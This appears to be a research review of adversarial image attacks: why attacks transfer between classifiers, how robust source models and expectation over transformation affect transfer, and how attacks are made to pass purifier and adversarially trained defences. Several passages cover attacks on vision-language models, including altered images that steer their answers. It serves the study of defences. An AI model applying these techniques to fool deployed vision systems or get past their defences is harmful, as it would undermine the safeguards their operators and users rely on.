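Flatness doesn't rank the attacks this way. The momentum attack had by far the smallest variation in loss but the second-worst transfer. Liu and Wang warn that this measure isn't comparable between attacks, because some reach much higher losses and so have further to fall. As in the linear example, flatness doesn't measure how far an attack is above the threshold. Survival depends on both, which may be why it predicted transfer better here.

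Tolerance to shifts of one pixel already improved transfer, six pixels gave the best result, and larger shifts did worse. Liu and Wang also varied the limit on how much the attack could change each pixel. Tolerance to shifts helped transfer roughly as much as raising this limit by two units on the 0-to-255 scale. At limits of 8, 10 and 12, the shift-tolerant attack beat the momentum attack at the next higher limit.

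The gains carried over to models very different from the source model. Liu and Wang showed attacked pictures to twelve vision-language models (chatbots that accept images), including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for the main object in one word. Shift tolerance raised the average success rate of the momentum attack from 30.3% to 35.7% and of the block-shuffling attack from 58.6% to 66.5%. Some of these successes may be cases where the model just used a different word for the same object, but that should affect both versions of an attack about equally.

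### Surviving one change and failing another

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found a much less consistent pattern than in the experiments above, where attacks that survived one kind of change also tended to survive others and to transfer. They studied segmentation networks, which assign a label such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. They used expectation over transformation to harden each attack against one of four changes, then tested it under all four. The table gives the network's score, which measures how well the regions it marks overlap with the true ones, so a lower score means a more damaging attack.

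| Attack hardened against | No change | JPEG compression | Blur | Colour jitter | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15.5 | 47.7 | 43.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| JPEG compression | 11.6 | 19.7 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 49.3 |
| Colour jitter | 12.0 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 32.0 |
| Greyscale | 24.4 | 17.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 |

Attacks hardened against JPEG compression or blur survived the colour changes less well than unhardened attacks. Under greyscale, the network scored 50.0 against the JPEG-hardened attack and 25.2 against the ordinary one. On unchanged images, though, the JPEG-hardened attack did more damage. Hardening can therefore make an attack stronger and more tolerant of one transformation but less tolerant of another.

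These results are compatible with the earlier finding that preparing for noise also helps against blur and compression. The colour jitter in this experiment changed every pixel by its own random amount, so of the four changes it was the closest to random noise. Attacks hardened against it also survived blur well, and they survived JPEG compression slightly better than attacks hardened against JPEG. The search for JPEG-hardened attacks had to rely on an approximation because compression has no usable gradient. Preparing an attack for random pixel changes seems to give it fairly broad protection, broader than preparing it for the loss of fine detail does. But even the jitter-hardened attack did worse than the ordinary one under greyscale. Arnab and colleagues leave open why some transformations prepare an attack for others so much better.

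All of these tests used a single network. Another part of the study, which used changes of scale, found that a very large gain in survival brought only a small gain in transfer. An attack made at full resolution did almost nothing when the same network processed the picture at half resolution, where the network kept 96.9% of its normal score. Attacks made on a version of the network that combines three resolutions reduced that figure to 20.0%. Three other networks kept between 80% and 86% of their normal scores under the full-resolution attack and between 74% and 81% under the multi-scale one.

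These attacks tried to make the network output a particular wrong label, which is usually harder to transfer than causing any error at all. The same difficulty may affect *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which uses an altered image to steer a vision-language model's answers. Its images withstood noise, JPEG compression, rotation and cropping, and worked with many different questions, but they transferred poorly to other models. An attack can therefore survive the usual transformations and still work mainly on its source model. The result doesn't show that robustness was useless for transfer, since every rival method in the comparison also transferred poorly.

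### Size, computation and strength

In some experiments, the robust attacks also used larger alterations. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) made alterations that vary gradually across the picture, like a soft shadow, instead of the usual speckle. (This smoothness describes the alteration itself, whereas flatness describes the loss around it.) Against a ResNet-18 classifier protected by a denoiser, which tries to remove adversarial changes, an ordinary attack succeeded 11.2% of the time, and smooth ones succeeded 43.7% to 66.2% of the time, depending on how smooth they were. But on the same classifier without the denoiser, alterations of medium smoothness had more than seven times the overall length of ordinary ones, so the denoiser had more to remove.

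For their transfer tests, Dabouei and colleagues rescaled every alteration so that its largest pixel change was 16. Smoothness then increased the VGG-16 to ResNet-101 transfer rate from 12.6% to as much as 23.5%. Even this comparison may favour smooth alterations, because they change many pixels by nearly the maximum, while spiky ones change only a few by that much. The researchers also built smooth universal alterations, each meant to work on many pictures. With the largest change fixed, making these smoother eventually reduced their success on three of five networks.

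Extra computation is easier to rule out as an explanation. The noise-averaging study gave both attacks 100 gradients. Liu and Wang ran the momentum attack for 300 steps to match the 300 gradients used by their shift-tolerant version, but the extra steps barely helped. On Inception-v3, the momentum attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, while the shift-tolerant attack reached 45.3%. Using more gradients of the source model's raw loss apparently makes the attack fit that model too closely.

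This control doesn't establish that shifts in particular matter, since averaging over other neighbours might work as well. Liu and Wang's results with the gradient-penalty attack suggest that the benefits of averaging over shifts and over random neighbours overlap a good deal. That attack already averages over random neighbours, and adding shift tolerance raised its transfer to the eight other models by only 3.0 points, from 78.0% to 81.0%. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the smaller gain, since the block-shuffling attack started higher, at 81.9%, and gained 8.1 points.

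Attack strength is the hardest factor to control for. Many of these attacks fool the source model on nearly every image, with or without the added robustness, so the success rate doesn't show whether an attack barely works or succeeds by a large margin. Averaging over neighbours may produce larger margins. If so, the invented example of a common cause would apply to these experiments too.

Some results count against the idea that robustness matters only as a sign of attack strength. Random resizing improved transfer while slightly reducing success on the source model. In the segmentation study, the attack hardened against greyscale did less damage than the ordinary attack on unchanged images but more under every transformation. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie et al., 2025) compares the losses that different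 attacks reach on the source model. It describes momentum attacks as finding high but narrow peaks, and attacks that sample their neighbourhood as finding lower but flatter ones. The attacks that find flatter peaks transfer better.

Niu and colleagues nevertheless regard the lower peaks as a drawback. Their method uses each gradient to choose where to sample next, which leads the search to flat regions with a higher loss. They report that it transfers better than earlier attacks. Robustness and strength may therefore both contribute to transfer. Separating their effects would require comparing attacks that reach the same loss on the source model but survive random changes at different rates, and none of the comparisons above does this.

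## Experiments that change how robust the source image model is

The experiments above kept the source model fixed and changed the search. Other researchers have run the same search on source models that differ in robustness and compared how well the resulting attacks transfer. Many small changes to an image barely affect a robust model's output, so an attack that fools the model might itself be robust to perturbation, and such attacks should transfer according to theory.

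### What adversarial training removes

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a classifier's average loss small on labelled images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the most damaging change of limited size:

minimise over θ: E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ of length at most r ].

x is a training image, y is its correct label and E is the average over the training set. The training program estimates the maximum by running a short attack on each image. Setting r to 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger r gives a more robust model.

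Training on attacked images pushes the model away from features that a change of length r can reverse (the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues), because a model that relies on them does badly on those images. The trained model's gradients then depend little on these features, so an attack that uses it as a source has to alter patterns that are harder to disturb. The attack can alter them because these experiments allow it to change an image by more than the source was trained to resist.

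Making the source model more robust could help or hurt transfer. Patterns that resist small changes, such as the shape of an animal, are more likely to matter to every model. But ordinary target models also use fragile features, and an attack that leaves those intact misses an easy way to fool them.

### Transfer rises and then falls

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested ten versions of the ResNet-50 classifier, with r between 0 and 5. They picked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and assigned each a random wrong class as the attacker's goal. The search took 300 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16. It already used momentum and random resizing, so any benefit from a robust source was in addition to the benefit of these techniques from the previous section. An attack succeeded only if the target model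 chose the attacker's class.

The table shows success rates for the loss function that, of the three tested, worked best with an ordinary source model. It raises the model's raw score for the chosen class. ViT is a vision transformer, which has a different design from the convolutional source, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

| Target | Ordinary source (r = 0) | Slightly robust (r = 0.1) | More robust (r = 1) |
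| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The slightly robust source is barely robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by about 0.07 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacks could make changes more than 200 times as long. Yet this small amount of adversarial training nearly doubled attack success on VGG-16 and quadrupled it on the second ResNet-50.

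At r = 1, success fell on all eight convolutional targets but rose further on ViT and CLIP. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many fragile features that ordinary targets rely on, so attacks built on it don't change those features. The difference between targets fits this account. Convolutional targets probably share many fragile features with a ResNet-50, so attacks that don't change those features work less well on them. Transformers seem to share few of these features, which would explain why attacks from the ordinary source hardly worked on them.

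The peak at r = 0.1 for convolutional networks also depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the standard training loss, success on VGG-16 rose from 9.6% to 59.4% to 69.3%, and six of the eight convolutional targets were more vulnerable at r = 1 than at r = 0.1. A robust source can partly make up for the weaker search that cross-entropy produces.

The researchers altered 990 photographs so that the source's last internal layer responded to each as it did to one of ten other photographs. They then compared the target's internal responses to each altered photograph and to the one it was made to match, using a similarity score where 1 means that the responses point in the same direction. For VGG-16, the similarity rose from 0.33 with an ordinary source to 0.53 at r = 0.1 and fell back to 0.33 at r = 5. It peaked at r between 0.25 and 0.5 for ViT and at r = 1 for CLIP. These peaks roughly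 match the peaks in attack success. The test shows that transfer reaches the target's internal features, but it doesn't independently explain why, because it also relies on attacks that transfer.

The results were different for robust targets, which were trained with r = 3. Attacks from an ordinary source failed on them, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust. On CIFAR-10, a little robustness in the source again helped against ordinary targets, but less than on ImageNet. The study's main weakness is that every ImageNet source was a ResNet-50.

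### Why a robust source can fool ordinary models

If ordinary models rely heavily on fragile features, it is surprising that an attack on a robust model fools them so often. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to a small part of a larger pattern, such as the whiskers of a cat, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. An attack that disturbs the larger pattern would then also disturb the part.

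They tested this by training a classifier on images in which only fragile features predicted the label, using the relabelling method of Ilyas and colleagues. They then evaluated it on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt so that only a robust model's features were informative. The classifier got between 21% and 23% right. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%.

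Some robust features could have remained in the training images, so the researchers also built a version in which robust features were paired with the wrong labels. These features should have pushed accuracy below chance, but the classifier still got 11% to 14% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, it got 22% to 24%. The two kinds of feature are therefore linked, but the stricter test leaves the size of the link on CIFAR-10 uncertain.

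### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall as a trade-off (they are not the group that described deceptive flatness). They measure two properties of the source:

- Smoothness is how little the loss curves around unaltered images. They calculate the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, and a small value means that the gradient changes little as the image moves.
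- Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the source's and the target's gradients on the same image. A value of 1 means that both models are most sensitive to the same change.

Smoothness in this sense is a property of the model, so it is a different measurement from the flatness of an attack. A smooth source model may well lead the search to flatter attacks, however.

The paper proves a lower bound on the chance that an attack fools both models. The bound rises when the source model is smoother, when the two models' gradients are more similar, when both models are more accurate, and when the attack fools the source more reliably. (The current version fixes an error in the original proof.) The bound depends on the image where the gradients are least similar, while the experiments measure averages, so the bound is more a reason to take the measurements than a prediction of their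 results.

A small amount of adversarial training made the source much smoother and reduced gradient similarity only slightly. With more training, smoothness levelled off while similarity kept falling. Transfer should therefore rise and then fall, and the experiments showed this pattern. Zhang and colleagues think similarity falls because adversarial training trains the model on images that don't resemble natural ones. The more the attacks distort the training images, the more the source's training data differ from the target's.

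They then compared source models trained in many ways, including on several kinds of altered data and with penalties on large gradients. Transfer had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.92 with gradient similarity, depending on the target and the size of the attack, and 0.41 to 0.77 with smoothness. Together, the two measures accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer. The attack's success rate on its own source was nearly unrelated to transfer, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.20. That doesn't rule out strength as a factor, because success rates again don't show by what margin the attack succeeded.

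Transfer can get worse even when the source model becomes smoother or its gradients become more similar to the target's. Label smoothing, which trains a model on less certain labels, made CIFAR-10 sources smoother but reduced their gradient similarity with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047. Attack success on VGG-16, with pixel changes of up to 8, fell from 71.4% to below 47%. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images, mostly made CIFAR-10 models less smooth. When the target had also trained on blends, using a mixup source raised gradient similarity from 0.038 to 0.160, but success fell from 69.3% to 54.4%.

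Attacks can also transfer better when the source is trained with a penalty on how strongly its outputs respond to its input. On ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 28.7% of the time, again with changes of up to 8. Adversarially training the source raised this to 52.1%, and using the penalty instead raised it to 68.5%. This is evidence that smoothness helps, but greater gradient similarity may also have contributed, because the same penalty increased it on CIFAR-10.

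As attacks get larger, transfer correlates more with smoothness and less with gradient similarity. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 as the target, raising the limit on pixel changes from 4 to 16 increased the correlation between smoothness and transfer from 0.54 to 0.75, while the correlation between gradient similarity and transfer fell from 0.91 to 0.76. Any attack has to start in the right direction, but a large one also needs a gradient that stays useful as the changes grow. Robust source models are smooth, but their gradients point in somewhat different directions from the target's, so they should be most useful for large attacks.

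Results from three commercial image-recognition services are consistent with this. The table shows how often attacks made on ImageNette sources caused an error. The lightly trained source used r = 1 and the heavily trained one r = 5.

| Service and limit on pixel changes | Ordinary source | Lightly trained | Heavily trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, 8 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Baidu, 8 | 30.0% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
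| Alibaba, 8 | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Amazon, 16 | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Baidu, 16 | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba, 16 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

The lightly trained source did best in every row, though by a negligible margin in the first row. The heavily trained source did worse than the ordinary one on all three services at a limit of 8, but matched or beat it at 16.

### Later tests disagree about ordinary targets

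*Defense That Attacks* repeated the comparison with four source designs, including a small vision transformer, and eight larger target designs. The researchers trained one version of each design ordinarily and another adversarially, against pixel changes of up to 2. They made untargeted attacks on 2,000 photographs, changing pixels by up to 16. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

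| Source training | Ordinary targets (78.3% before the attack) | Adversarially trained targets (64.3% before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The robust sources had a modest advantage against ordinary targets, doing better in 27 of the 32 pairings, and a very large one against robust targets. Most of the exceptions paired closely related designs, such as two DenseNets, which probably share enough fragile features for an ordinary source to work well. The study tried only one level of adversarial training per design, so it can't show whether transfer rises and then falls as the source becomes more robust.

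The researchers attribute the result to shared visual concepts. Their maps of important pixels in a photograph of an ostrich showed that a robust DenseNet responded to the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. This fits the feature account, but maps of selected images only illustrate it.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary targets. They limited pixel changes to 4 and took robust models from a public leaderboard of defences. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, replacing ordinary sources with robust ones lowered success by an average of 35 percentage points across the attacks they tested. Against robust targets, the same replacement raised success by about 6 points. Against a leading robust transformer, one attack succeeded 0.5% of the time with an ordinary source and 8.2%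 with a robust one.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Djilani and colleagues describe their models as extremely robust and those of Zhang and colleagues as mildly robust, and the 2021 experiments had already shown that transfer to ordinary targets falls at high robustness. The smaller attacks should also make gradient similarity more important, which favours an ordinary source when the target is also ordinary.

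One of their attacks also gives some evidence that the level of robustness matters. It first retrains the source at a high learning rate, which they think weakens its robustness. Attacks made this way from the robust source succeeded 81.3% of the time on the ordinary target, close to the 87.4% for those from the ordinary source.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship. The researchers ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted a strong attack, then randomly picked one source from each tenth of the ranking. For every attack method, the correlation between a source's robustness and the transfer of its attacks was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness wasn't a significant factor. But a correlation across ten models has to exceed about 0.63 in size to pass the usual test of significance,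 so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A linear correlation also can't detect a rise followed by a fall. And because every source had a defence, the study provides little evidence about the step from an ordinary model to a slightly robust one.

The studies agree much more about robust targets, against which attacks from robust sources clearly succeed more often than attacks from ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found this with simple attacks, as did Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' tests against a VGG-16 with strong adversarial training, attacks from an ordinary source succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for attacks from a source with the same training as the target. How much this threatens robust models depends on the size of the pixel changes. The 13.2% accuracy in *Defense That Attacks*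 came from changes eight times as large as those the targets had trained against. With changes of up to 4, the best attack on the leading robust transformer in *RobustBlack* succeeded only about 12.5% of the time, even with robust sources and feedback from the target.

### Whether survival explains the gain

Attacks made on a robust source model can transfer better, but that doesn't mean they transfer because they survive perturbation. The main experiments tried the attacks on other models without testing them under noise or compression. Making the source robust also changes which features the attack alters, how smooth the loss is and how closely the source's gradients match the target's, among other things. Any of these changes could improve transfer whether or not the attack tolerates random changes.

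Survival is usually measured on the source model, which wouldn't separate the robustness of the attack from that of the model. A robust model tends to give steadier answers when an image changes slightly, so attacks on it could have a low destruction rate even if the attacks themselves are no more robust. A fairer test would take attacks made on ordinary and robust models, keep those that fool the same third model, and compare how many still fool it after noise is added.

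The fall in transfer at high robustness is a problem for the idea that surviving perturbation makes attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that source models kept getting slightly smoother as adversarial training became stronger. If smoother source models produce attacks that tolerate more noise, survival should keep improving while transfer to ordinary models declines. Survival and transfer could still rise together against robust targets.

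## Image attacks made to pass a defence

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, by Hanrui Wang and colleagues, tests most directly whether attacks made to pass one defence also work on other defended systems. The researchers attacked one defended system with full access to it, then tried the same images on other systems with similar defences. Success rates were very high across purifiers and much lower across adversarially trained models.

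### Stricter rules for measuring transfer

Many of the experiments above let attacks change each pixel value by up to 16 and counted any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues argue that these rules can overstate transfer. Changes that large may spoil a picture enough to confuse many classifiers, even if they share no particular weakness.

They used seven methods to make attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, then tried the attacks on three classifiers of other designs. The attacks started from 500 photographs that every classifier had labelled correctly. The table compares a plain many-step attack with the method that transferred best, which transforms the image during the search.

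| What counts as success | Limit on pixel changes | Plain attack | Best transfer attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any wrong label | 16 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| The attacker's chosen label | 16 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| The attacker's chosen label | 4 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

At the smaller limit, the best method still fooled its source model on 96.4% of images, so the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% is a loss of transfer, not a failure of the search. But the fall doesn't show that distortion explains the rest of the original 71.9%, because a tighter limit also weakens attacks that exploit a real shared weakness, and forcing a particular label is harder in any case. The plain attack could change pixels by just as much but fooled the other classifiers only 6.2% of the time, so distortion of that size isn't enough by itself. The transforming attack might make coarser, more damaging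 changes. A control with random changes of similar coarseness could test this.

The choice of source model mattered as much as the method. At a limit of 16, plain attacks made on an adversarially trained transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, which is consistent with the advantage of robust source models reported in *Defense That Attacks*. Wang and colleagues mainly count an attack as successful if it causes any wrong label at a limit of 4, and their results below use this rule unless another limit or goal is given.

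### Through one purifier and past eight others

For the purifier tests, the researchers placed eight purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. Three are simple: a mean filter (which averages neighbouring pixels), a Gaussian filter (which adds a little noise and then blurs) and heavy JPEG compression. The other five use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. As *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) explains, a diffusion purifier adds random noise to the picture, then removes it step by step. The more noise it adds, the more alike attacked and clean pictures become before the generator rebuilds a natural-looking picture from what is left.

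Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack directly. According to *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023), earlier methods failed because the purifiers are random, calculating gradients through so many steps takes a lot of memory, and the gradients shrink or explode along the way. Wang and colleagues worked around these problems by making their attacks through a ninth purifier, DDIM, which uses diffusion but has only three denoising steps. At each step of the search, they averaged the gradient over five random runs of DDIM, which is expectation over transformation with the purifier as the transformation.

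The table shows how often three versions of the plain attack caused a wrong label. One was made without accounting for purifiers, one to pass the mean filter and one to pass DDIM.

| Purifier in front of the classifier | Ordinary attack | Made through the mean filter | Made through DDIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
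| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Over the eight purifiers, the ordinary attack averaged about 16% and the attack made through DDIM about 80%. The paper's own averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, also include the classifier with no purifier. The paper's rules exclude pictures that any system mislabels before the attack, but its purifier results list error rates of 2.2% to 13.0% on clean pictures, so the exclusion may not have applied here. Even if it didn't, those errors could explain only a small part of the 80%.

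Which purifiers an attack could beat depended heavily on which one the attacker had prepared for. Attacks made through the mean filter beat that filter every time, and also beat the similar Gaussian filter. They worked only 7% to 13% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers, hardly more often than the ordinary attack, but 44.4% of the time against the fifth, MimicDiffusion. Preparing for the mean filter also halved the attack's success on the classifier with no purifier.

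Wang and colleagues explain the difference by mapping where each purifier's output still depends on small changes to its input. For each map, they added random noise to a picture five times and compared the purified results. In some places the output hardly changed, or shifted the same way whatever the noise was. An attacker can only use the places where the output still follows the noise, and stronger purifiers leave fewer of them. An attack made through the mean filter relies on many places that a diffusion purifier will smooth over. An attack made through DDIM has to use the few that remain, which weaker purifiers also leave open.

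This is a reasonable explanation, but the maps are weak evidence for it. The researchers report that the maps of every pair of purifiers were similar, and take this as a sign of shared weakness. But their similarity score also rises when two purifiers smooth over the same places, which are no use to an attacker, so two purifiers could score as very similar because they have the same strengths.

A smaller test, more directly relevant to survival, varied the number of random DDIM runs per step. Cutting the runs from five to one lowered the attack's success from 63.6% to 49.0% against DiffPure, from 82.2% to 67.4% against JPEG compression and from 87.6% to 69.0% with no purifier. Using ten runs raised the five-run figures by one to four percentage points. Preparing the attack for more of one purifier's randomness thus helped it get past other purifiers, much as averaging over noise helped attacks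 transfer between classifiers. But five runs also supply five times as many gradients, which may itself make the attack stronger, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of survival.

The high rates don't depend on one attack method. Five earlier methods, run through the same DDIM purifier, had average rates of 48% to 76% across the eight purifiers. The weakest method calculates its gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. That is nearly true of a light filter, but a diffusion purifier noticeably alters even clean pictures.

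### All the purifiers protected the same classifier

In every purifier test, the same ResNet-50 labelled the purified picture, and the attacker had full access to it. An attack that gets past DDIM and then DiffPure therefore works against two kinds of processing, but it hasn't been shown to work on a different model. The result is less like a test of transfer than like the tests by Arnab and colleagues, which took attacks hardened against one transformation and tried them against others on a single network.

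Wang and colleagues reply that they fixed the classifier on purpose, to isolate the purifier's contribution, and that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee success. The failure of mean-filter attacks against most diffusion purifiers supports the second point. It shows that the purifier matters, but the classifier may also matter.

Their own figures suggest that the classifier matters a great deal, although the tests also differ in other ways. At a limit of 16, attacks made through DDIM produced the attacker's chosen label 81% of the time on average across the eight purifiers. Under the same rule, the best attack made on an undefended ResNet-50 averaged 11.7% on three other classifiers.

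The purifier results would apply directly to a company that puts a private purifier in front of a publicly available classifier. An attacker could download the classifier and use any strong purifier as a stand-in for the private one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly advises researchers who test defences to use a source model as close to the defended one as possible. If the classifier is private too, the attack has to transfer to a different purifier and a different classifier at once, and the purifier tests don't measure how often it would.

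An earlier experiment did change the classifier. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, used a diffusion model during the search to keep attacked pictures looking natural. Their attack on a ResNet-50 did better than an ordinary one against that classifier with a purifier in front of it, and also transferred better to four other classifiers, although they designed it for neither purpose. They suggest that a diffusion purifier removes changes that look unnatural and leaves natural-looking ones.

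Survival and transfer both rose after a single change to the search, but the transfer test was not demanding. All four targets were residual networks, the same broad design as the source, and the test allowed pixel changes of up to 16.

### Defended systems with different classifiers

In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested transfer between whole defended systems, most of which had different classifiers. They built nine systems for CIFAR-10 and chose 1,000 pictures that all nine labelled correctly. For each system, they picked the attack that worked best on it, with pixel changes of up to about 8, and tested the attacked pictures on the other systems. On average, only 21.6% of the attacked pictures fooled another system.

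Three of the nine systems allow a comparison that Rathbun and colleagues don't make explicit. All three use the same type of classifier, but they first apply one, five or ten random transformations to the picture. The attack averages its gradients over these transformations, so attacks made on systems with more transformations had to survive more random change. The table gives each attack's success on the system it was made for and its average success on the other six systems.

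| Random transformations in the source system | Success on the source system | Average transfer to six other systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 96.6% | 6.4% |
| Five | 85.0% | 10.5% |
| Ten | 56.5% | 21.5% |

Transfer rose at each step for all six targets. Five of them use classifiers unrelated to the source's, and the sixth uses a related one only in a preliminary stage. The attack's success on the source fell as transfer rose, so higher success there can't explain the gain. Here, a more demanding defence led to attacks that transferred better across models.

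The evidence has limits. The classifiers behind the transformations may differ, since developers of such defences usually train the classifier on transformed pictures. The evidence also lacks a comparison with an undefended version of the classifier. Even the attacks made against ten transformations failed on the other systems nearly four times out of five.

In the same data, attacks transferred more often between systems that shared a type of classifier. Within the group of three, attacks made on one system fooled another 63% of the time on average, compared with 13% for the six systems outside the group. Attacks also transferred more easily from stronger defences to weaker ones, as they did among purifiers. Attacks made against the system with five transformations fooled the system with one 95.7% of the time, compared with 54.2% in the other direction.

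Rathbun and colleagues used low transfer to help the defender, who picks one of seven systems at random for each picture, with carefully chosen probabilities. This kept accuracy at 56% against the attacker's best mix of attacks, compared with 45% for the best single system. Wang and colleagues warn that such random switching may fail if one attack works against every option. Both can be right, because switching between purifiers in front of one classifier would probably add little protection, while switching between systems with different classifiers makes attacks harder.

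### Weaker transfer between robust models

Adversarial training builds the defence into the classifier, so trying an attack made on one adversarially trained model against another also tests whether it transfers across models. Wang and colleagues made plain attacks on four robust classifiers of different designs and tried each attack on the other three. The attacks caused an error 5.8% of the time on average, ranging from 1.4% to 13.6%.

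Part of the reason for the low figure is that robust classifiers resist attacks of any origin. Even attacks made directly on the four classifiers succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. To allow for this, the paper divides the transfer rate by the success rate of an attack made directly on the target:

normalised rate = (success of the transferred attack on the target) / (success of a direct attack on the target).

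An attack made on one of the robust classifiers is between 10% and 32% as effective as an attack made on the target itself.

The normalised rate is useful for comparing targets that differ in robustness, but it is a poor measure of danger. A transferred attack that works 1.4% of the time is a minor threat, however often the direct attack works. A more thorough direct attack would also lower the rate. The rate is not a true share and can exceed 100%, because the two attacks may fool the target on different pictures.

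Wang and colleagues also tested the transforming attack that had transferred best between ordinary classifiers. Between robust ones, its transfer rate averaged 5.9%, about the same as the plain attack's. They conclude that transfer between robust models comes mainly from the models' shared sensitivity and not from clever attack design. But the transforming attack succeeded on its own source models only 11% of the time on average, against 30% for the plain attack. It must have gained something from tolerating transformations, since it transferred equally well despite this much lower success rate. At a limit of 16 it also transferred better, at 48.5% against 37.2%.

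The results for vision-language models are similar. The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and swapped the encoder that turns the image into a form the language model can use. One encoder was the ordinary CLIP, and the other three, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, were adversarially trained encoders of the same design. Attacks made on one robust encoder and tested on another caused wrong answers 6.0% to 11.8% of the time. Direct attacks on the robust encoders succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time, so the normalised transfer rates run from 43% to 91%.

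Attacks transferred most often between FARE and SimCLIP, which were both fine-tuned without labels. This suggests that similar training leaves similar weaknesses. But every test used the same language model, so these figures also measure transfer between components rather than complete systems.

Attacks transferred better from robust models to ordinary ones than the other way round. With two classifiers of the same ResNet-50 design, plain attacks made on the ordinary one fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and attacks made on the robust one fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Adjusting for the robust model's greater resistance narrows the gap, to about 1% and 6%. The gap was wider with larger attacks. At a limit of 16, attacks made on CLIP fooled the robust encoders less than 1% of the time, while attacks made on the robust encoders fooled CLIP 28% to 31% of the time.

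The explanation is much the same as for purifiers. The researchers' maps again show that robust models respond mainly to the object in the picture, while ordinary models respond to changes across the whole picture. Much of an attack on an ordinary model therefore alters areas that have little effect on a robust one, but a change to the object affects both. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) had already reported that defended models base their decisions on different regions from ordinary ones, and gave this as the reason ordinary attacks transfer poorly to them.

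A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a defended model can look robust just because its weaknesses differ from the source model's. The robust ResNet-50, for example, withstood 99.6% of the attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50, but direct attacks on it succeeded 32.2% of the time.

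### Whether attacks overfit to a defence

An older finding seems to contradict the idea that attacks made to pass a defence transfer more widely. In their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) write that attacks strong enough to get past a robustly defended model transfer less well than attacks made on undefended models. They suggest this is because the stronger attacks may have "overfitted" to the model they had to beat. They cite *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016).

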